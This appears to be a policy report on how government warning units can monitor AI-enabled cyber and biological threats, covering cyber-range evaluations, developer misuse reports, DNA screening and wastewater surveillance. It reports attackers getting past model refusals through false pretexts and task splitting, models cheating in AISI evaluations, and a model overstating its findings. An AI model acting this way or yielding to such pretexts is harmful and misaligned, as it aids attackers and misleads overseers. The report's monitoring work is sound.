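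AISI sets out the estimate's weaknesses. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens, so the tests can no longer measure the limits of the strongest models. But the pre-Mythos trend doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving one out gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported that Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals, independently estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

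The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that the latest models continue a long-term trend and are not a sudden jump. It cites a roughly accurate forecast of scores on a software engineering benchmark, which is weaker evidence about cyber attacks than results on AISI's cyber tasks. Even the slowest of these rates makes last year's assessment out of date, so the dispute has limited importance for a warning unit.

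### From a test range to a defended network

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It has no defenders or defensive software, models are not penalized for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the goal. In a real network, defenders who notice an attack at the fifth step can stop it there. If they had even a 5% chance of stopping it at each of the 32 steps, only about one attack in five would succeed. Because of these differences, AISI said in April that it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

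AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks, software that detects malicious activity on each machine, and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

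Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The cost of running either model would not deter many criminals.

Zero Energy still had no security team watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had switched off one of Windows' main password protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and had disabled the models' safeguards. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, although they had no login details. Repeating the test 12 times makes luck an unlikely explanation, but does not correct for this mistake, which affected every run. AISI plans to test the next version from both outside and inside the network.

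Other conditions may have held the models back. Help Net Security notes that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results, which AISI calls "a floor, not a ceiling". Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. His reason, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, was that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

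Tests on real products help fill the gap. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, asked GPT-6 Astra to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges at the top "Elite" level (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Because Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, a unit should check which tasks a model completed before relying on a difficulty label.

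Testing can also go wrong. In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations, so a unit should ask whether someone has checked the records behind a surprising score. AISI also found that raising the limit on computing power changes both measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. In August, it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents in one of its tests acted against real people. It resumed most testing around the start of October, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A lack of new results during such a pause is not evidence about the threat, and a unit with only one testing partner will have no new results until the pause ends.

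### What developers can see

In November 2025, Anthropic published the best-known report by an AI developer on misuse of its own model. It described an espionage campaign by a group Anthropic called GTG-1002 and attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state. The operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to common hacking tools. They divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and told the model it was working for a legitimate security company.

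Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. According to Anthropic, the model's output also overstated its findings and sometimes included login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

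Outside security researchers objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as network addresses) that let other defenders search for the same intruder. Without them, outsiders could not confirm the account or easily use it. Some critics had never managed to get such reliable work from a model and doubted that the attackers had, while others suspected marketing. Critics also pointed out that the tools were ordinary ones that defenders already knew how to detect. These objections are fair, especially to the 80 to 90% figure, because humans could have made the difficult decisions even if the model did most of the work. The objections are weaker against the central claim that a state-backed group ran much of an intrusion through a commercial model.

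Google's threat intelligence group published a broader account the same month. The group found that hackers linked to China, Iran and North Korea had used Gemini, Google's AI model, for tasks such as researching targets, writing deceptive messages and developing malware. One Chinese-linked user got past a refusal by claiming to be in a capture-the-flag competition. Google also described malware that Russian military hackers used in Ukraine, which used an open-weight model to generate commands as it ran. Google discovered this by studying the malware, because the hackers had not used Gemini.

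That example shows the main gap in developers' reports. A developer sees only its own customers, and nobody can monitor an open-weight model that an attacker runs on a private computer. A fall in reported misuse is therefore hard to interpret. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get round its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attackers switch to another company's model, OpenAI will see less misuse while the number of attacks stays the same.

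Developers also send a signal when they rate a model higher on their own risk scales. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability Critical if the model can do either of two things without human help: find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and in September it classified the model as Critical. The Zero Energy result resembles the second criterion, although the target was a simulation.

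When the level changes, the unit should call the developer the same day. The unit should still make its own assessment, because the company decides what counts as "many" systems or a "hardened" one and has a commercial interest in the answer. The unit will learn more from the test results behind the level than from the level itself.

### Attacks, flaws and criminal markets

By late 2026, the evidence of AI in real attacks came from more than a single company's account. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warned on 13 November about a free tool in which AI agents carry out most stages of an intrusion. ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to one, most often a cheap Chinese model from DeepSeek. Various attackers had used it since at least August, in some cases going from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three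 hours. In South Korea, they stole personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

The FBI described techniques in enough detail for defenders to look for them, which Anthropic did not do in 2025. The published details also show that ordinary defences help, since protective software on individual machines blocked some attempts to move deeper into a network. ARTEX is noisy enough that it may trigger alerts, but the attack can be over before anyone responds. The time from first access to administrator control is therefore worth tracking alongside the number of attacks.

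Reports from victims show real harm, but they are incomplete. Between September 2025 and August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, gave support in 337 cases and judged 80 of those nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Phishing victims often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the message, so any count of "AI-assisted" attacks depends partly on how thoroughly investigators check for AI use.

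In November, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks than in the previous six months combined (ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). Some of the rise probably reflects more attacks, given the spread of ARTEX, but the FBI's alert may also have led more victims to look for signs of AI. A unit can separate these effects by having the same investigators apply the same criteria to a random sample of incidents every month.

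Coincidence can also produce a false trend. The ARTEX alert came out during a series of failures at Microsoft, American banks and the US air traffic system. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reported that officials linked none of them to the tool. An analyst who logged every outage that week as a possible AI attack would have recorded a surge that nobody could substantiate.

Counts of newly found software flaws are just as easy to misread, because they rise when either attackers or defenders search harder, as defenders did in the two British pilots. How useful the flaws are to attackers is more informative. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser and measures how close it gets to running its own code on the target, which can give an attacker control. In a July comparison, the strongest models reached that step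 on an average of 20 of 41 flaws, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached it on none (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). A unit can track how many real-world flaws have working exploits and how soon attacks begin after a flaw is published. If attacks usually come before operators can install a fix, the unit needs to warn them sooner or recommend a temporary protection.

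Criminal markets can show which abilities attackers want and what they will pay for them. Google reported in 2025 that the market for illicit AI tools had matured, with sellers offering help with phishing, malware and finding software flaws. But sellers exaggerate in their advertisements, and a tool's popularity does not prove that criminals use it. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet by early November, but some may belong to legitimate security testers. A tool deserves more attention once investigators have found it in unrelated attacks.

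Markets also show how attackers get access to closed models. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents stealing the keys customers use to pay for AI services, then using those keys to fund further theft. A rise in stolen keys is therefore a warning sign even if the price of hacking tools stays the same.

### Open-weight models and the time left to prepare

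Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't withdraw them or ban a user, and users can often remove the safeguards. Defenders therefore have only until open-weight models catch up with closed ones to prepare for misuse of the new capabilities. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this lag at 4 to 7 months for cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6, released that February. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

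If a developer releases a closed model in January and testers find a new attack capability that month, the same capability may be freely available between May and August. If the unit needs six weeks to repeat the tests and write a warning, defenders have between two and a half and five and a half months left. Giving the unit access before release would give defenders longer, because AISI measures the delay from the closed model's release to the open-weight model's release. The unit should plan for May, since the delay has been getting shorter and AISI thinks its tests slightly understate what open-weight models can do.

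The delay can also vary with the measure used. Kimi K3, released in July, averaged 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, close to Opus 4.6's average five months earlier. But it completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. An attacker who can try repeatedly can succeed without a high average. With a true success rate of 10%, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, although in a defended network the failed attempts might raise the alarm.

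Price also matters. AISI estimated that a full run on its range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model was weaker on the range, but an attacker can afford to use it against many poorly defended targets.

It is uncertain whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps as quickly. AISI cautioned in July that its estimate does not predict this, and Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench suggest that some skills take longer to spread. Haigh nevertheless expects open models to have abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, based on a delay of 4 to 6 months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so that delay, applied strictly, would mean January to March. Criminals may start using such models soon afterwards. ARTEX appeared in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August.

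### A sample set of indicators

A unit can turn these signals into a short list of indicators and agree in advance what level of each should trigger an investigation. Otherwise, analysts may explain away an alarming result. The levels below are illustrative, and a unit should adjust them once it has a few months of its own data. Reaching one does not by itself justify a public warning.

| Signal | Source | How often to check | Level that triggers a closer look |
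|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks on test ranges | Testing institutes | Every frontier model and major new checkpoint | First completion of a range that no model had solved |
| Length of cyber tasks that models complete | Testing institutes and independent researchers | Quarterly, and after each major release | A model exceeds the trend's margin of error, or completes nearly all the longest tasks |
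| Developer's own cyber risk level | Developers | Same day as any announcement | A developer raises a model's level or cannot rule out a higher one |
| Misuse of closed models | Developers' security teams | Weekly, and at once for a live campaign | AI carries out several stages of an attack on a real target |
| AI-assisted incidents | Victims, the national cyber agency and ISACs | Weekly count; monthly random sample | The share in the sample doubles from one quarter to the next |
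| Speed of intrusion | Incident investigators | Monthly | Attackers typically gain administrator control faster than operators can isolate a machine |
| Newly found flaws | Software makers, researchers and the national cyber agency | Daily for severe flaws; monthly for trends | Attacks typically begin before operators can install the fix |
| Criminal tools and stolen AI keys | Police, intelligence services and security companies | Weekly | Investigators find the same tool in two unrelated attacks, or thefts of keys double in a month |
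| Open-weight capability | Testing institutes | Every leading open-weight release | An open-weight model completes a range that only closed models had solved, or the delay falls below four months |

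## Monitoring AI-enabled biological threats

Because there are few past attacks to learn from and no single signal can reveal every attempt, a biological unit has to look for signs at every step between an idea and an outbreak. Tests of AI models, suspicious requests to those models and suspicious DNA orders can give warning before anyone releases a pathogen. Sick patients and genetic traces in sewage can give warning only after a release, but they may still reveal an attacker whom every earlier check missed. The research organisation RAND warns that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop a weapon with AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

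### How much AI helps people in the laboratory

The most alarming results come from tests of knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models scored 55 to 61% without human help. Novices who used AI scored 28%. The test shows that a model can diagnose a problem an expert has described, but not that a novice would describe the problem correctly or have the skill to fix it.

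Uplift is the improvement in people's performance when they have AI as well as their usual tools. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) measured it on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models often did better alone than with novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance.

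However, the best evidence about physical laboratory work did not show that AI helped novices complete it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and 77 also had the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Only 4 of those 77 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without AI.

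This result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers therefore pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could have hindered people moderately or helped them a lot, but its effect is unlikely to be close to the fourfold gain that Zhang found in tasks done on a computer.

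Other details suggest some benefit. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and people who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. One explanation for the limited benefit is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by watching and doing. Another is that the models often gave incorrect advice, as SecureBio (a biosecurity non-profit) and RAND found when they analysed participants' conversations with them, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

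The difference between these explanations matters for forecasting. If participants were held back mainly by a lack of hand skills, better models might change little until they could watch people work and correct them. If the main obstacle was bad advice, a newer model could remove much of it even if users stayed the same. The trial's results are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against using them as a worst-case estimate. The trial made some things easier than they would be for an attacker by supplying a fully equipped laboratory and switching off the models' safety filters. It made others harder by limiting participants to four hours a day and giving them only four hours of training in how to use AI.

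Half of the participants came from biological subjects, but the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. People with that training may be the more urgent concern. In 2024, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* described a trial of GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students. AI raised the accuracy of the experts' written answers by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, although neither gain was statistically significant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that trained people might gain more because they can ask more precise questions and recognise a bad answer. In a newer trial, described in Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists with AI wrote significantly better plans than those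 with only the internet, but none of the plans was fully workable.

By December 2026, no one appears to have published a wet-lab trial (one involving real laboratory work) of novices using 2026 models. The closest substitutes measure something narrower. For example, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection compared how well its model Beam and Kimi K3 helped novices plan work on one dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material uplift, but acknowledged a small sample and a significant outlier. Given those problems, the question is better treated as open. Reflection says that wet-lab trials are at an early stage.

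*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tested whether general models can use specialised protein-design software. Its results suggest that the best models reduce the expertise needed for much of a viral protein design workflow. A model that does the specialist's computer work itself poses a different danger from a chatbot that coaches a novice. But the benchmark did not compare people working with and without AI, so it doesn't measure how much less expertise people need.

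### What the developers' thresholds mean

Developers have to choose safeguards before they have perfect trials. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened theirs because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risks. CB-1 covers help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do much greater damage. In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached but not CB-2. In June, however, it wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

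This is compatible with the trial by Hong and colleagues, which measured how often novices succeeded with mid-2025 models, while Anthropic was judging whether newer models were dangerous enough to need stronger protection. A developer can reasonably treat a threshold as reached when the evidence is unclear, because underestimating a model could do so much harm. A warning unit should therefore ask whether "reached" means that the developer has found the ability or only that it can't rule it out. It should also ask for the test results, because a developer could raise its safeguards without any new evidence, or leave them unchanged when an old test has become too easy to be useful.

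Risk will probably rise more slowly than laboratory skill, because an attacker also needs materials, time and a reason to attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a finding of fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That number deserves little weight as a measurement, especially since experts and forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks.

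Sceptics put most weight on the last of these. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim points out that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the article adds that those who do rarely have the necessary expertise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies that AI may supply that expertise to malicious people of average ability. Both can be right, because the rarity of past attacks is good evidence about a time when expertise was scarce but becomes less informative as expertise gets easier to obtain. A government unit should therefore pay to repeat the laboratory trial whenever models improve substantially, and include people with laboratory training as well as novices.

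### Suspicious requests to AI models

Developers may see an attempt at misuse while it is still a conversation with a model. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that developers use software to block suspicious questions or replace the answers with safe ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also monitor how accounts behave. These three companies vet users who want access to the most advanced biological abilities. Vetting helps a warning unit as well as the developer, because a request that would be routine from a vaccine laboratory may need closer review if it comes from an anonymous account.

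Biological threats are hard to monitor because legitimate and harmful work can require the same information. Suppose a million people ask a model about virology in a year and ten of them intend harm. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others will produce about 1,000 false alarms and nine correct ones. If the developer sends every flag to the government, officials will spend nearly all their time on innocent people. Before reporting a user, the developer should look for more specific evidence, such as a stated harmful aim or a return under new accounts after repeated refusals.

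As with cyber misuse, a month with few reports may mean that misuse went undetected. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with both legitimate and harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. Users may also spread their questions across several companies' models. University of Cambridge research described in the Irish Times found that Boko Haram militants had used tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI and DeepSeek for purposes that included designing explosive devices. A biological weapons project spread across companies in this way would be just as hard for any one of them to spot. A unit that receives reports from all of them could notice the same person, or the same unusual project, appearing in reports from several companies.

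### Orders for synthetic DNA

A company that sells synthetic DNA may be the first to notice someone who has moved from planning to gathering materials. Before filling an order, a careful company compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. A match is usually innocent because many laboratories study dangerous organisms. But the company can check the customer's name, address and stated purpose, which may be far more than an AI developer knows about a user.

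Screening fails if the customer finds a company that doesn't screen or uses a laboratory that has its own DNA-making machine. It can also fail if the sequence resembles nothing on the list, a problem that AI may make worse. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses don't infect people, but they show that a useful design need not copy a natural organism. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that some screening programs missed them. They worked with the programs' makers on a fix before publishing, as security researchers do with a software flaw.

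A 2024 White House framework required federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened orders. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025. In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire listed a report in *Science* that the government had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, to "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts. For a warning unit, it matters whether such rules cover every seller or only those that serve federally funded laboratories, and whether a company must report an order it refuses.

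Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree to it before it becomes law. Voluntary guidance may work well with large companies that care about their reputation. It does little about small sellers that save money by not screening, and a customer rejected elsewhere would look for one of these.

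A screening company also needs to know whom to call. Earlier American guidance directed companies to the FBI, which can investigate a person but is not set up to compare orders across the industry. A company could keep the FBI as its first contact and send the warning unit a copy of the report, including the customer's identity, the delivery address, the general type of match and the reason for concern. It should send the sequence separately through a secure channel, under the unit's rules for hazardous information. The company would hold the order while the unit asked other sellers whether the same customer had approached them.

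The unit should promise a quick answer, perhaps within one working day, because most held orders will belong to legitimate scientists, and a company that loses customers over delays will report less. It should also collect monthly counts of refused orders, including those that seemed harmless. Two refusals for the same customer at different companies are worth an immediate call, even if neither company found its own case alarming.

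### Patients and sewage

If an attacker gets past all these checks, the first sign may be a sick person. Doctors can tell a unit how severe a disease is and whom it affects, which a laboratory can't learn from sewage. But a clinical report exists only if the patient seeks care and the doctor orders a suitable test. Lungfish (2026), an American project that monitors wastewater and air, stresses that environmental samples don't depend on anyone's access to healthcare or decision to get tested.

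Most wastewater programmes test for a list of known germs. A PCR test, for example, copies a chosen piece of genetic code until there is enough to detect. It is cheap and sensitive, but it finds only germs that contain that piece. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can also pick up an unexpected or engineered virus. But nearly all the fragments come from something else, mostly harmless microbes, and the laboratory has to pay to read those too.

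The United States already has a network of this kind, called CASPER. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* reports that a typical sample produces about a billion read pairs. A read is a short stretch of genetic code, and both reads in a pair come from the same fragment. Software automatically flags known dangerous pathogens and searches for signs of genetic engineering. By early 2026, CASPER had published 1.3 trillion reads and SecureBio had greatly expanded its collection of nasal swabs. A swab covers only one person, but it is taken where respiratory viruses are most concentrated.

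Aircraft waste may reveal a new virus early, because long-distance travellers can carry it between continents within a day. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) describes work on this waste with Ginkgo Biosecurity and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. McLaren adds that detection can depend less on whose waste is in the sample than on how abundant other microbes are relative to the virus.

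### How many people are infected before the alarm

In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated how much sequencing it takes to detect a new virus. They combined data from earlier wastewater studies with estimates of how many people in each area were infected at the time. In the southern California data, when 1% of the population caught COVID-19 in a week, about 6 of every 100 million sequencing reads came from SARS-CoV-2.

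If the alarm sounds after 100 viral reads, a laboratory that finds 6 viral reads per 100 million must sequence about 1.7 billion reads to trigger it. Viral reads accumulate in proportion to infections, so a laboratory that sequences 1.7 billion reads every week will reach 100 viral reads when about 1% of the population has been infected. In a city of a million people, that is 10,000 infections. Ten times as much sequencing would reduce the number to 1,000, and a hundred times as much would reduce it to 100.

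The cost depends heavily on the sewage and on the laboratory's methods. The table gives estimates for a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 at a single site, with an alarm after 100 viral reads.

| Source of the data | Weekly reads to detect at 1% infected | Yearly cost at 1% infected | Yearly cost at 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern California | 430 million | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
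| Southern California | 1.7 billion | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| Ohio | 260 billion | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |

If a government budgeted from the northern California figures but got Ohio's results, its system could detect little in time. Governments should therefore pilot monitoring at each type of site before committing to a national network. Viruses that spread through the gut generally cost less to detect, because infected people shed more of them into sewage.

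Laboratories can also use molecular probes that pull the genetic material of selected viruses out of the sample before sequencing. In the two Californian datasets, this cut the yearly cost of detection at 0.01% to $287,000 and $69,100. But the probes may make the system worse at finding viruses they don't target, and finding those viruses is the reason for using metagenomic sequencing. A unit that can afford it should process part of each sample with probes and part without.

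These calculations leave out the time between taking a sample and getting a result. Rice (2025), in *Simulating detection of COVID-19 with wastewater MGS*, puts this at five or six days and estimates that early US infections doubled every 3.9 days. At that rate, the 10,000 infections in the example become about 24,000 before anyone sees the result if the delay is five days, and about 14,000 if it is two. Doubling sequencing brings the alarm forward by one doubling time, the same gain as cutting 3.9 days from shipping and analysis.

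Rice also simulated a national system with a budget of $10 million a year, though he calls the result very rough. The system would have raised the alarm between 20 and 23 February 2020, when about 11,000 to 19,000 Americans had been infected. With ten times the sensitivity, it would have done so 12 or 13 days earlier, when fewer than 2,000 had been infected. However, Rice assumes that 5 viral reads are enough to trigger the alarm. If it took 100, as Grimm and colleagues assume, the alarm would come about 17 days later. The simulation also treats the country as one evenly mixed population, whereas a real outbreak might start in a city with no sampling site.

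Five reads are enough only if the unit trusts them, so false alarms matter. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, since renamed SecureBio Detection, ran its search for engineered viruses on 35 billion read pairs of sewage data. The search produced 14 alerts. Staff could quickly dismiss 13, and the other was a known engineered sequence derived from HIV. At CASPER's typical depth, that much data equals about 35 samples, and a small team can check 14 alerts by hand.

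When an alert passes this check, officials must still decide whether it is worrying and how to respond. The Center for Health Security (2026), a research centre at Johns Hopkins University, notes that they have no standard framework for either decision. A unit can prepare a simple sequence of steps: retesting the stored sample, sending a targeted PCR test to neighbouring sites, and asking hospitals about unexplained illness. If each step has to wait for a meeting, the delay will cancel out the days of warning gained by spending on sequencing.

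### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain is funding work on several of these signals. Its National AI Biosecurity Initiative, announced in October 2026, includes £100m for the AI Biosecurity Lab and, Eastern Eye reports, £65m for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures against priority pathogens. The lab will work with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, so its findings can reach officials who can act on them.

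The lab can also draw on up to £200m of support from two AI companies. According to the Cabinet Office, OpenAI will provide £100m in computing power and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic will provide up to £100m in credits, model access and technical support. Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research will collaborate on research. One-third of the often-quoted £300m total is therefore public money. The rest is company support, much of which the lab can use only on the donors' own products.

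The lab may depend on companies whose models are part of the danger. It may hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses a donor, and a detection system built on one company's model may stop working if that company withdraws the model. The government and the industry also have close ties. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes praise for the project from Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to advise the Prime Minister on AI.

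Clifford defends the arrangement by arguing that frontier AI, British science and government expertise can together detect threats earlier and speed up treatments. Only a few companies have frontier models, so a lab that refused their help would have to work with weaker tools. Involving three rival companies also makes it harder for any one of them to control the lab, and AISI, which the government funds separately, remains responsible for testing how dangerous the models are. This case explains well why the lab needs the companies, but it is less convincing about what happens when the lab and a company disagree. The lab should settle that in its contracts, which should guarantee access for a fixed period, the right to publish without a donor's approval and the freedom to use competing models.

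The separate £65m (about $87m) may do as much for early warning as the lab itself. If the government spent all of it on sequencing, it could run a system on the scale of Rice's simulation for more than eight years. But the money also has to pay for countermeasures, so the government will have to weigh earlier warning against having a treatment ready.

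## Getting information from AI developers

An AI developer may learn that a model is dangerous months before anyone outside the company. A warning unit can learn some of this by testing the model before release or by reading the developer's test results. After release, the unit depends on reports of misuse and incidents. It can also hear from rival developers and from the company's employees, who may tell it things the company would not.

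### Testing models before release

Access to an unreleased model lets the unit check the developer's claims while there is still time to act on them. In the United States, CAISI gets this access by agreement. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that those three companies signed in May 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements from 2024. The article describes these five as all the major American developers, but *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Meta had still not signed in late June, when the White House was pressing it to join.

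According to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, so evaluators can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. The agreements also let CAISI test models again after release, work in classified environments and bring in specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May.

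The agreements give CAISI access to AI models, but Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said that the centre lacks the staff and computing power that large companies have for rigorous testing (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). CAISI also has no permanent legal standing, so a future administration could close it without asking Congress.

AISI's access is voluntary too. In 2025 the British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These provide for cooperation but give AISI no right to demand access to a model. AISI publishes many of its results on named American models, which helps defenders who have no security clearance. CAISI's classified testing can draw on intelligence about what hostile states want, but officials may then be unable to publish the results.

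Britain's access also depends partly on US government decisions. When the US restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, its order covered foreign persons anywhere in the world, which on its face included AISI's British staff. A country without frontier developers should ask in advance for its testers to be exempt from such orders.

Any access agreement should state which version of the model the unit will receive, whether its safeguards will be on, and which other agencies may see the results. If the agreement doesn't name those agencies, an evaluator who finds a danger may have to negotiate with the developer before telling the cyber agency.

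### The American framework for covered frontier models

Executive Order 14409 is meant to give the government routine early access to the models with the most advanced cyber abilities. According to the text in the Federal Register, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and CISA. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as infrastructure operators, which the developer can help the government choose. The public may wait longer than 30 days.

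The order rules out compulsory licensing, but A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that participation may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days. The current 30-day window is too short for a unit that needs six weeks to repeat the tests and write a warning. Such a unit would have to start work before the window opens, using the developer's own results.

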